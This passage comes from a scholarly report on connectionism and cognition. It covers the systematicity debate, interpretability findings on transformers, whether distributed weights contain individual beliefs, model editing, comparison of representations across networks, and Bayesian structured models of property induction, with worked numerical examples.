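### Possible or guaranteed?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991) that a pattern that isn't present can't cause anything, so it can't explain how people think. The word "cat" is on the page whenever somebody writes "the cat eats the canary", but the pattern (1, 2) does not appear when Smolensky's four units hold 2.2, −0.4, 2.0 and 1.0.

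This is wrong because a process can depend on structure without the parts being present separately, as the example shows. If the two numbers in each half of the sum are a and b, replacing them with 0.96a + 0.28b and 0.28a − 0.96b gives (2.0, 1.0, 2.2, −0.4), which means that the canary eats the cat. The same fixed weights reverse any sentence of the form "X eats Y", including sentences about animals that are new to the network, without ever extracting either animal. Chalmers showed something similar with learned patterns by training a network to turn encoded active sentences directly into passive ones.

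Their other objection is that Smolensky showed only that a network *can* be systematic. If systematicity is a law of the mind, a theory of the mind must entail it, and a modeller could just as easily build a tensor network that can represent John loving someone but not someone loving John. Robert Hadley found this argument untenable and said that if it counted against Smolensky, it would probably count against every connectionist system that existed then. It may also count against classical systems, because a programmer can write a grammar in which "John" appears only as a subject. Neither architecture guarantees systematicity without an added assumption about which roles and fillers go together.

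Marcello Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* likewise used Smolensky's scheme to argue that connectionists can account for systematicity without a classical system. But *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) was right that it was generally unclear whether the various connectionist models met the original challenge. Smolensky's scheme does not explain how a child's brain comes to use the multiplication, because the designer supplies it.

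A network that learned its own structured patterns would be a better answer. In 1990, Mark St. John and McClelland trained one to read a sentence word by word and then answer questions about who did what to whom. Hadley objected that most words usually appear in most positions during such training. The harder test, which became known as strong systematicity, is to understand a word in a position where it never appeared in training. According to Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, standard feedforward and recurrent networks can't pass this test if each word has its own input and output unit. This limit applies to the Rumelhart network for the same reason as in Marcus's example. Overlapping input patterns would help, but then the modeller has to justify the overlap.

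### How systematic are people?

Some critics replied that thought is not systematic. In *Systematicity redux* (2009), McLaughlin argued that the premise is plainly true once stated clearly. It surely holds in simple cases, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. It is less clear that people apply rules regardless of content, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires.

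Hampton found in 1982 that people would agree that car seats are chairs and that chairs are furniture, but deny that car seats are furniture. Martin Jönsson and Hampton later found that people are more willing to accept that all sofas have backrests than that all uncomfortable handmade sofas do, although the first statement implies the second. In both cases, people seem to judge by how well the thing fits their idea of the category. The Rumelhart network would probably make mistakes of this kind.

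Yet people can also follow the rule. The students who memorised "All PIMs are BOTs" drew the right conclusions, though slowly. Aidan Feeney and colleagues, in a commentary published alongside Hampton's, described a study in which ten-year-olds judged whether arguments were valid, including some with unbelievable conclusions. The children who did best had better working memory and were better at suppressing a tempting response. Feeney and colleagues took this and similar results to mean that people have a fast, associative way of thinking and a slower one that applies rules, and that Rogers and McClelland had modelled only the first.

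### One question after another

In 1986, Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton proposed a connectionist account of slow, step-by-step thinking, using multiplication as an example. Most people know at a glance that 7 × 8 is 56, but to multiply 343 by 822 they write down a partial result and work from it. In their account, each step is a single act of recognition, and the paper holds the structure of the problem. With practice, people can imagine the paper instead of using it. Hinton later distinguished intuitive inferences, which a network makes by settling once, from rational ones, which require it to settle several times in a row.

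A network could infer in two steps that a dax is a zav. Given "dax", it outputs "wug", and when "wug" is fed back in, it outputs "zav". To do this, the Rumelhart network would need inputs for categories as well as items, and a way to select the next query. It would also have to learn the two new facts quickly, which presumably means that the outputs come from the hippocampus. Rogers and McClelland did not build any of this, but the proposal would explain why the students needed more time for each extra link, and why people who answer at once may say that car seats aren't furniture.

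A classical theorist can fairly say that the marks on the paper are symbols and that arithmetic is a set of rules for manipulating them. But on the connectionist account, the symbols are mostly outside the head, and people learn to use them late and with effort. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that all thought has symbolic structure, including the thoughts of two-year-olds and dogs.

### Learning to combine

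Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They trained recurrent networks to translate commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. After training on a random 80% of about 21,000 commands, the best network got over 99% of the rest right. In another test, it learned "jump" only on its own, while practising other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice" and "run and look left". It then got only about 1% of the new commands containing "jump" right. People would expect a child who had learned a new verb to be able to follow it with "twice" added, so this looked very much like the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted.

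Whether a network can apply rules to new combinations turned out to depend a good deal on training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on a long series of invented languages. In each one, it saw a few examples and had to work out new combinations, so the only thing worth learning was how to combine the parts. They compared it with 25 people on a language of nonsense words, in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating something three times. People got about 81% of the answers right and the network about 82%, and it made some of the same kinds of mistake. Its error rate on the "jump" problem was also below 1%.

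The network contained no symbols and no built-in rules for combining them, so the result shows that a network can acquire systematicity from experience, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought impossible without implementing a classical system. But the network failed completely on commands that required longer sequences of actions than it had practised. Its training was also designed to teach the skill under test. Children don't learn from thousands of miniature languages presented one after another, so the result doesn't show that they acquire systematicity the same way.

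### Inside language models

Researchers can now examine how trained transformers keep track of structure. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer to give the value of a variable in short programs with lines such as "a = 5" and "b = a". The value could be up to four steps back, among irrelevant lines. The network at first gave random numbers, then relied on a shortcut that favoured the early lines, and finally learned to follow the chain of assignments. By changing activations and watching the effect on the answer, the researchers found that the network used its internal patterns as a memory with addresses and moved values from one place to another. The network learned this mechanism without having it built in, and it is close to what Marcus had said networks need.

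In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell, Huang and colleagues report a related mechanism. The models had to continue sequences that follow a rule such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. Some components in the early layers replaced the words with something like "A" and "B". Components in the middle layers predicted the next letter, and those in later layers retrieved the word it stood for. Marcus and colleagues had used the same sort of rule in 1999 to show that seven-month-olds can tell "ga ti ga" from "wo fe fe" after two minutes of listening. They argued that simple networks could not explain this ability.

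Other binding in these models is messier. Given "Ann loves pie" and "Tim loves jam", a model can answer the question "Who loves pie?" Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine language models on ten tasks of this kind. The models relied partly on position, for example retrieving the first name for the first food. Position became unreliable in the middle of a long list, where the models relied more on the food itself or on a direct pointer to the name. A description that combined all three mechanisms matched the models' predictions 95% of the time. A textbook symbol system would use one method that works equally well at every position.

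The difference between information in a model's prompt and information stored in its weights also matters, and it matters more for a theory of semantic memory. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the child only 33% of the time. A model has no such difficulty when both names are in its prompt. GPT-4 is now an old model, and people also find some facts easier to recall in one direction. But the result fits the Rumelhart network fairly well, in that slow changes to the weights stored the fact in the direction it appeared in training, while a separate, more flexible process handled structure in the current context.

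Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion is no longer tenable as a claim about what networks can do. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. A proof checker rejects any step with the wrong structure, however plausible it looks. A system that works with a checker can write down its steps and use the checker's responses, much as people use paper for long multiplication, so some of the symbols may be outside the networks. How networks do the rest, and whether people do it the same way, are still open questions. The mechanisms in Wu and colleagues' transformer can be described as a classical system that the network has learned to implement. On that description, the second branch of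 the fork is a much weaker objection, because the network acquired the system by learning, and the network's workings explain where the system breaks down.

### The language of thought again

The classical theory has meanwhile found new support in psychology. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The Best Game in Town*, list six properties that one would expect of a language of thought:

- It has separate parts.
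- Its parts stay the same whichever role they fill.
- It joins predicates to the things they are about.
- It has logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- Its contents can enter into many kinds of inference.
- Its concepts are abstract.

None of these features is decisive alone, they say, but the features appear together in cases where people are unlikely to be talking to themselves. For instance, people briefly holding several objects in mind can forget an object's colour but still remember its orientation, which suggests that memory stores the two separately. Infants of 12 months seem surprised when a scene contradicts a conclusion they could have reached by elimination.

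This evidence bears directly on people, unlike the work on language models. But the six properties describe what a system can do, and a network may have most of them to some degree. For example, Smolensky's patterns keep fillers and roles independent, though the patterns have no separate parts. In a commentary on the article, Oved and colleagues argued that neither neural networks nor a language of thought is enough on its own.

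Some of the evidence from children is also less clear than it looks. In a 2016 study by Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey, an experimenter hid one sticker in each of two pairs of cups, then showed that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair therefore had to contain a sticker. Children of three and older tended to choose it, but those of two and a half did not. If infants already have "or" and "not" in a language of thought, it is odd that they can't use them in this game a year and a half later.

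## Do distributed weights contain individual beliefs and shared concepts?

If people think in an inner language, each belief can be a separate sentence that the mind can add, use or forget independently of the others. Quillian's hierarchy also stores facts separately, so one could erase the link from "canary" to "can sing" and leave every other fact in place. The Rumelhart network has no separate link for each fact. Each weight helps produce many answers, so it is hard to say what in the network could be the belief that canaries sing.

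It is also hard to say when two networks share a concept, since their hidden patterns for the canary can differ even when they produce the same answers. People's brains presumably differ at least as much, yet people seem to share the concept well enough to talk about canaries.

### Networks A and B

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network, Network A, to classify sentences as true or false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs code the animal and the last eight code the property, so "dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The training set had ten true sentences, such as "fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "cats have gills". Backpropagation adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

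The network also gave sensible answers to sentences outside its training set, accepting "cats have legs" and rejecting "cats have scales". The input codes for dogs, cats and fish overlap equally, so they do not make cats more similar to dogs than to fish.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same 16 sentences and one more, "fish have eggs". In Quillian's hierarchy, a new fact adds an identifiable link. Networks A and B differed in many weights, and no single part of B stored the fact about eggs.

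This comparison exaggerates the effect of one fact, because two networks trained on identical sentences would also differ throughout if they started from different random weights. Teaching the extra sentence to the trained Network A would have been a cleaner test. But backpropagation would have changed weights that the other sentences use, so the conclusion about storage would probably still hold.

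### What common sense assumes about beliefs

According to Ramsey and colleagues, everyday psychology assumes propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are separate states that each have a meaning and can cause other beliefs and behaviour. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

Their other example is Inspector Clouseau, who hears a butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could conclude that the butler is lying from either belief or from both. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which he used. In Network A, the same weights store all the sentences and produce each answer, so Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask which stored sentences contributed to an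 answer.

People also commonly assume that those who share a belief form a real group, about whom one can make useful predictions. Networks A and B both store the fact that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists. Ramsey and colleagues argue that these networks share nothing that one could describe in terms of units and weights.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if networks like these give the best account of human memory, then beliefs don't exist, a view called eliminativism. They thought it was too early to say whether such networks would succeed. Their conclusion applies only to networks that spread information widely, whose hidden units have no individual meanings, and that modellers offer as accounts of psychology rather than of the brain's machinery. Anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the same argument to reject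 the networks. Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to like the argument for that reason.

Beliefs may exist even if common sense is wrong about how they work, just as the planets exist even though Ptolemy was badly wrong about them. Ramsey and colleagues instead compare beliefs to phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They do so because nothing in Network A looks enough like a belief, though they admit that this is a judgement call.

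### Beliefs at another level of description

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that no separate part of the network stands for a single belief, but argues that a belief spread over many weights could still be a real cause in psychology. Similarly, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia causes the disease even if its complicated chemical structure has no special place in biochemistry.

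Egan also argues that the common-sense idea of belief includes no view about how the mind stores beliefs. Six-year-olds are good at working out what other people believe, and nothing suggests that they have views about storage. Common sense does imply, for example, that a robot whose every movement Martians controlled from a distance would have no beliefs of its own, however normal it seemed. But such limits rule out far less than propositional modularity would if it required beliefs to be stored separately.

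This is a good answer to the demand for a separate part, but it doesn't identify which belief Clouseau used. The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test for that, which Stich describes and criticises in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991). Under this test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it, so we don't need to find the belief in the weights. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur.

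Stich objects that the test gives the wrong answer about Clouseau. Suppose he reached his conclusion using his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test implies that the belief about the train was not the cause. But this problem isn't special to networks. If two people throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, the second would have broken it anyway. We can still tell which stone broke the window by tracing its path, but there seems to be no such path to trace in Network A.

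In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) offered a network as a counterexample. They said its stored representations could act separately while sharing the same units and connections. Ramsey replied that no feature of their network was both truly distributed and truly separate. He was more inclined to agree with them about whether people who share a belief form a real group.

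Networks that work in several steps may give a better answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that one-way networks like A are too weak to explain even short-term memory. In the connectionist account of long multiplication, a person produces one result and then works from it. Clouseau could likewise produce "the train isn't running" and then use it to reach "the butler is lying", while the pattern for the hotel stays inactive. There would then be a definite answer about which belief he used, even though the same weights store both.

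Ramsey and colleagues had rejected treating patterns of activation as beliefs because a pattern lasts only a moment, while people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials when they think about something else. They also rejected treating a belief as the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern, because such dispositions can't act separately. Egan sees no need to choose, since the weights could explain how a belief lasts and the activation could explain how it is used. This seems right for slow reasoning. It helps less with answers that take a single step, but the common-sense idea of belief may be indefinite there too. If someone says at once that robins have feathers, it is not obvious whether they used a belief about robins or one about birds.

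Henry's forgetting a fact about his keys is also an odd example to use against a theory of general knowledge. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus would store such a fact in a sparse pattern, so Henry could forget it without losing others. Patients with semantic dementia, however, lose the distinctions among many animals together. Propositional modularity may therefore describe recent, particular facts fairly well but general knowledge badly.

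By 1991 Stich had come to doubt that such arguments could establish eliminativism. He argued that when a theory turns out to be badly wrong, there is often no fact about whether its terms refer to anything. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by Clark, Stich (1994) added that philosophers on all sides had been guessing what ordinary people assume about beliefs, when only experiments could settle it. Clark had suggested, for instance, that nobody can have a concept without being able to notice past mistakes in using it. Stich was fairly sure that his cat could not do this, but that his family would still insist the cat had beliefs.

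### Can one fact change on its own?

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found that such networks store facts separately in some hidden way. Whether one can change a single fact in shared weights depends partly on arithmetic, and the four-item network from the linear theory shows how such a change can work.

Suppose each hidden unit carries one mode, and we want the network to output that canaries can't move. The last two columns of the table show two ways to change the weights from the hidden units to "moves".

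| Hidden unit | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Training subtracts | Targeted edit subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

An item's output falls by the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the amount subtracted from the corresponding weight. Training on the canary alone lowers its output by 1 and the salmon's by 0.37. The salmon's drop is the interference that McCloskey and Cohen discovered. The targeted edit also lowers the canary's output by 1 but leaves the other three outputs unchanged, apart from rounding.

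So one can remove a fact without changing the others, even though no weight encodes only that fact. All three weights that the edit changes also affect the answer about the salmon, and the first two affect the answers about the plants. But the edit requires knowing every item's pattern, and it is exact because the network has four hidden units for four items with independent patterns. With many more items than hidden units, changing these weights for one item would usually disturb others.

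Meng and colleagues made similar edits to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave a model a prompt about a subject such as the Space Needle and added noise to the subject's name until the model failed to complete the fact. They then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the activations in some of the middle layers at the end of the name helped most to recover the right answer. Changing the weights in one such layer made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they reworded the prompt.

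In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that knowing which layers this method seemed to identify as storing a fact was almost no help in predicting which layers were best to edit. An edit can change a model's answer even if it isn't made where the model normally stores the fact, if the model stores it in one place at all. Cohen and colleagues reported in the same year that edited models often failed to infer what followed from a new fact. For example, a model that had learned that a man had another son might not change its answer about who the son's siblings were.

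Egan had pointed out that people don't gain or lose beliefs entirely one at a time either. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that nobody can ring him. So an edit that changed only one sentence would be a poor imitation of a change of belief.

AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues, 2025) limits each weight change to directions that should leave other stored facts alone, much like the targeted edit in the table. But *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that earlier tests had greatly overstated how well editing methods work, because they fed the models parts of the correct answer. When the models had to write their answers unaided, the success rate fell from above 95% to below 40%.

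Some philosophers no longer require beliefs to be stored separately. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state must meet four conditions to count as something like a belief. It should usually be accurate, fit with the model's other such states, work the same way across different subjects, and affect what the model does. A state could meet all four while sharing its weights with thousands of others. The editing results fit this approach better than that of Ramsey and colleagues. Researchers can often change one answer and affect others in ways that partly make sense, but they can rarely isolate a fact completely.

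### When do two networks share a concept?

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a pattern's meaning depends on its position among the network's other patterns. On this view, known as state-space semantics, the canary's pattern means what it does partly because it lies near the robin's and far from the oak's.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that positions can be compared only within a single space. Two networks with different units have spaces with different dimensions, and matching them requires knowing which dimensions mean the same thing. But sameness of meaning was what the theory was supposed to explain. They also argued that if every meaning depends on all the others, people could hardly communicate or learn a language.

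Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that one can compare the distances between patterns without matching the dimensions. Here is a small example with two networks, one with two hidden units and one with three:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.5) |
| Robin | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.35, 0.8) |
| Oak | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) |
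| Distance from canary to robin | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Distance from canary to oak | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Distance from robin to oak | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Every distance in Network 2 is one and a half times the matching distance in Network 1, even though the patterns look unrelated. The correlation between the two lists of distances is therefore 1, the highest possible value.

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to label 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They coded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the senses of different species. Three codes used measurements of the light from each sample, while the fourth was little more than a serial number. They trained five networks on each code, each with three hidden units.

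The correlations between distances were all above 0.87 among networks trained on the same code. They were all above 0.8 across the three codes based on light, and somewhat lower with the serial numbers. Some of this agreement existed before training, because two of the light-based codes had nearly the same distances. The third had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those two, so training brought these networks closer. But every network also had to sort the samples into the same five groups, which would produce high correlations even if the networks differed on finer similarities within a group.

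The method shows that Fodor and Lepore were wrong to think that networks with different units can't be compared, but it doesn't show that people's concepts have similar positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Calvo Garzón's objection that two people know very different things about their grandmothers, including their names, ages and looks. If everything a person knows affects the position of a pattern, the two patterns for "grandmother" may have quite different neighbours. A defender of Churchland can say that sharing a concept is a matter of degree, but would then have to explain how much similarity is enough.

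The distances between patterns also don't determine what each pattern represents. In the four-item network, swapping the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose would leave every distance unchanged. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by labelling each pattern with the colour sample that produced it. That is reasonable, but the label depends on a connection between the network and the world, so a pattern's meaning can't consist only of its position.

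### Same answers, different distances

Networks that give identical answers can have different distances between their hidden patterns. In the four-item network, the canary's hidden pattern is 1.41 from the salmon's and 1.65 from the oak's. Tripling the weights into the third hidden unit and dividing the weights out of it by three leaves every answer the same, because the two changes cancel out. But the canary's pattern is then 4.24 from the salmon's and 2.59 from the oak's, so by this measure the canary is now more similar to the oak than to the salmon.

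Saxe and colleagues showed that if two linear networks learn the same table of facts using the smallest possible weights, meaning the lowest possible sum of squared weights, the distances between their hidden patterns must be identical. In the example, the change raised this sum from 12.8 to 19.9, so the result doesn't apply to the altered network. Two such networks may still differ by a rotation, which changes the activation of each unit without changing any distance.

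A network that starts from very small random weights ends up close to this solution on its own, while one that starts from large weights may not. The result also assumes that the inputs are unrelated and that both networks learn from the same facts. It therefore gives a reason why learners with similar experience might share a similarity structure, but doesn't guarantee that two people do. Saxe and colleagues cite studies that found similar structure in the brain activity of different people, and across people and monkeys.

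Such findings need careful interpretation, because similar distances can have different causes. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that comparing brains with networks in this way can lead to wrong conclusions about how each system works. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete" with competing measures of similarity, and says that researchers still have no clear answer to what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

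### Which layer holds the concepts?

This report has so far treated a network's hidden patterns as its concepts, but Rogers and McClelland's model also has input and output units labelled "canary" and "fly", which could be the concepts instead. Snedeker (2008), in *Reading Semantic Cognition as a theory of concepts*, points out that if these units are the concepts, the network learns new facts using concepts that never change, whereas if the hidden patterns are the concepts, it simulates conceptual change.

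Each choice has a drawback. The first implies that a child would need the concept of flying before learning that canaries fly. Fodor accepted something like this, arguing that people learn a concept by testing hypotheses, and that they can't test a hypothesis they have no means of expressing. Clark thought networks avoid the problem because their random starting weights don't express anything. That is true of the Rumelhart network's Representation layer, but the network's Attribute units give it a fixed vocabulary before training begins.

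On the second, the concept of a canary starts out almost the same as the concept of a rose and shifts with every training example, so there is no particular point at which the network acquires it. Stich raised a similar problem for Clark, asking when a pattern begins to represent something and whether it can do so by degrees. Laakso and Cottrell's method at least lets us measure degrees, by comparing a network's distances at epoch 100 with those at epoch 150.

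Rogers and McClelland need the second reading if their theory is to compete with Carey's, in which children acquire new concepts as they grow up. They can also reply to the problem about flying, because they treat the network's inputs and outputs as what a child perceives. A "fly" unit would then stand for the sight of something flying. But a sparrow taking off looks very different from a gull gliding. The model uses a single unit for both, so the modeller has already done part of the grouping that the child would have to learn.

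## Do structured probabilistic or hybrid models explain the findings better?

The Rumelhart network contains no taxonomic tree, but structured probabilistic models include one as an explicit part of what a person knows. They use the tree to work out how likely two kinds of living thing are to share a property, rather than following Quillian's rule that each property belongs at one node. An exception such as the pine is therefore only improbable under these models.

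Much of the evidence for these models comes from property induction. An experimenter tells people that some animals have an unfamiliar property, such as a particular gene, and asks how likely other animals are to have it. People can't recall the answer, so they have to infer it from what they already know about the animals.

### Three animals on a tree

*Inductive reasoning about causally transmitted properties* (Shafto, Kemp and colleagues, 2008) describes a model that uses Bayesian inference to estimate which animals have a property. The model starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and revises the probabilities when evidence arrives.

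There are eight hypotheses about which of a canary, a robin and a cat have a given property, such as a gene, ranging from none of them to all three. The prior over these hypotheses comes from a tree. One branch leads from the root to the cat, and another leads to a bird node, which splits into branches to the canary and the robin. As in the hierarchical data that Saxe and colleagues analysed, the property starts at the root, present or absent with equal probability, and passes down the tree, sometimes switching between present and absent along a branch. In this example, the chance of a switch is 0.1 on each of the short branches to the canary and the robin, 0.2 on the branch from the root to the bird node, and 0.3 on the long branch to the cat.

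The likeliest way for all three animals to have the property is for it to start out present and never switch, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.227. Adding the rarer routes brings the total to 0.253. The same method gives the other priors:

| Animals with the property | Prior |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.253 |
| Canary and robin | 0.157 |
| Canary and cat | 0.045 |
| Canary only | 0.045 |
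| Robin and cat | 0.045 |
| Robin only | 0.045 |
| Cat only | 0.157 |
| None | 0.253 |

Suppose we learn that the canary has the gene. The likelihood is the probability of this evidence under each hypothesis. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the hypothesis includes the canary and 0 if it doesn't. This leaves the first four rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.5. The robin has the gene in the first two of these, so the probability that it has the gene is (0.253 + 0.157) / 0.5 = 0.82. For the cat, it is (0.253 + 0.045) / 0.5 = 0.60.

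The same calculation explains why varied examples are more convincing. If the canary and the robin have the gene, the probability that all three do is 0.253 / 0.410 = 0.62. If the canary and the cat have it, the probability is 0.253 / 0.298 = 0.85. People reason this way too. Tenenbaum, Kemp and Shafto's *Theory-based Bayesian models of inductive reasoning* gives an example in which horses, seals and squirrels make a stronger case for a property of all mammals than horses, cows and rhinos do.

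The likelihood can also reflect how someone chose the example. If a teacher picks one at random from the animals with the gene, the canary has a one-in-three chance of being picked under a hypothesis that includes three animals, but is certain to be picked under "canary only". Dividing each prior by the number of animals in the hypothesis lowers the robin's probability of having the gene from 0.82 to 0.71 and the cat's from 0.60 to 0.46. *Probabilistic models of cognition* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2010) reports that preschoolers and even infants generalise more narrowly when an example is deliberately chosen in this way. The Rumelhart network has no natural way to use this information, because it learns which properties an item has but not why someone pointed the item out.

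### Genes follow the tree and diseases follow the food

A disease spreads differently from a gene. Shafto and colleagues model it with a food web, in which each animal has some chance of catching the disease from outside and some chance of passing it to its predators. The rates that best fitted people's judgements in the experiments were 0.1 for catching it from outside and 0.5 for passing it on. Suppose that the cat eats both the canary and the robin, and the canary is ill. The cat stays healthy only if it catches nothing from outside (0.9), from the canary (0.5) or from the robin (1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95). The probability of that is 0.43, so the probability that the cat is ill is 0.57.

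| Known to have it | Asked about | Gene (tree) | Disease (food web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | Robin | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Canary | Cat | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Cat | Canary | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The tree gives the same answer in both directions, but the food web doesn't, because a sick cat could have caught the disease elsewhere.

To test the two models, Shafto and colleagues gave people cards showing which of seven species ate which, and which belonged to the same group. They used two sets of species, one ranging from kelp to humans and the other made up of mammals. Half the participants judged how a disease would spread from one species to another, and the other half judged the same pairs for a gene. The table shows the correlations between the models' predictions and people's ratings, with the kelp-to-human set first.

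| | Disease ratings | Gene ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food-web model | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.33, −0.10 |
| Tree model | 0.27, 0.12 | 0.91, 0.90 |

People who had no cards also distinguished the two kinds of property. In an experiment with familiar food chains, such as carrots, rabbits and foxes, their average rating for the spread of bacteria was 5.1 out of 7 from prey to predator and 4.4 from predator to prey. Direction made no difference to their ratings for an enzyme.

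This is strong evidence that people use more than one kind of knowledge about the same animals. It is weaker evidence of how people choose which kind to use, since the researchers decided which model to apply to each question. Many questions presumably require both kinds. *Combining causal and similarity-based reasoning* (Kemp, Shafto and colleagues, 2006) describes a Bayesian model that combines causal links between properties with similarities between animals.

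The Rumelhart network can also treat properties differently, as it did when "can queem" and "has queem" spread to different plants. It is harder for the network to capture the direction in which a disease spreads between predator and prey. In the linear theory, a new fact spreads from the canary to the cat according to how much their hidden patterns overlap, and the overlap is the same in both directions. The result can differ by direction only if one pattern is larger overall, which doesn't depend on which animal eats the other. Tenenbaum and colleagues objected that it was unclear how to extend Rogers and McClelland's network to such causal cases, and that nobody had shown a close quantitative fit between the network and people's judgements. The second objection is fair, though the network addresses development and brain damage, which the models of property induction do not.

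### Discovering that animals form a tree

Shafto and colleagues supplied the tree and the food web. In *The discovery of structural form* (2008), Kemp and Tenenbaum asked how a learner could find out that animals form a tree at all. Their model considers several forms, including clusters, chains, rings, trees and grids. A simple rule generates each form by repeatedly splitting one node into two. The model then searches for the form F and the particular structure S that are most probable given the data D:

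P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

The first term is high if items close together in the structure share many properties. The second favours simpler structures of the given form. A complicated graph can fit almost any data, so this term stops the model from adding nodes that explain very little. The third term is the prior for the form.

The model found a tree for animals, a ring for colours and a chain for the votes of US Supreme Court judges. When given only five features of each animal, it grouped the animals into separate clusters, and it switched to a tree when given more. Like the deep linear network, it can therefore seem to reorganise its knowledge suddenly, but the change comes from replacing one form with another.

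The choice of form affects inferences. Griffiths and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned that a kind of Native American artefact occurs near, for example, Houston, Durham and Orlando, and judged whether it occurs near all major American cities. A two-dimensional map predicted their answers better than a tree did, but the tree did better on questions about animals. *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning* (Kemp and Tenenbaum, 2009) added a threshold model, which suits properties that depend on a single scale, such as strength. If poodles can bite through wire, Dobermans probably can too, because they are stronger.

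Kemp and Tenenbaum gave their 2008 model a list of possible forms. The model selected the form that suited animals, but it could not have found one that was missing from the list. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016) accepted this as a weakness in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*. Their new model has no list and is biased toward graphs with few connections, so trees and rings can appear without anyone specifying them beforehand. This is much closer to the connectionist position, although the model still represents its knowledge as an explicit graph.

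### Is the disagreement about levels?

Griffiths and colleagues defended structured models in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2010, alongside a connectionist article by McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), *Letting structure emerge*. Both articles discuss three levels of explanation that David Marr, who studied vision, had set out in 1982:

- The computational level concerns what problem the mind has to solve and what a good solution would be.
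- The algorithmic level concerns the steps and representations that the mind uses to solve it.
- The hardware level concerns how the brain carries out those steps.

Griffiths and colleagues think research should start at the computational level. For them, the eight hypotheses about the gene describe what a good reasoner should conclude, and people need not list hypotheses or apply Bayes' rule to reach it. They describe connectionist networks in the same way, since training a network by backpropagation amounts to searching for the most probable weights, given a prior that treats all weights alike or favours small ones. So networks also have priors, but the modeller may not know what they are. Griffiths and colleagues prefer to state their assumptions and try different ones, and they think connectionists commit too early to graded patterns and weak priors. They also point out that a simulated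 network may solve a problem without anyone understanding how, and that its behaviour may depend on details of neurons that are modelled incorrectly.

McClelland and colleagues reply with the example of an anthill. Ants carry dirt outside when certain gases build up, and this produces passages that look planned, although the ants have no plan. In the same way, a tree may describe what people know about animals without playing any part in how they think. If so, a researcher who assumes that the mind selects a tree will study a process that doesn't occur. McClelland and colleagues call such structures "occasionally useful but often misleading".

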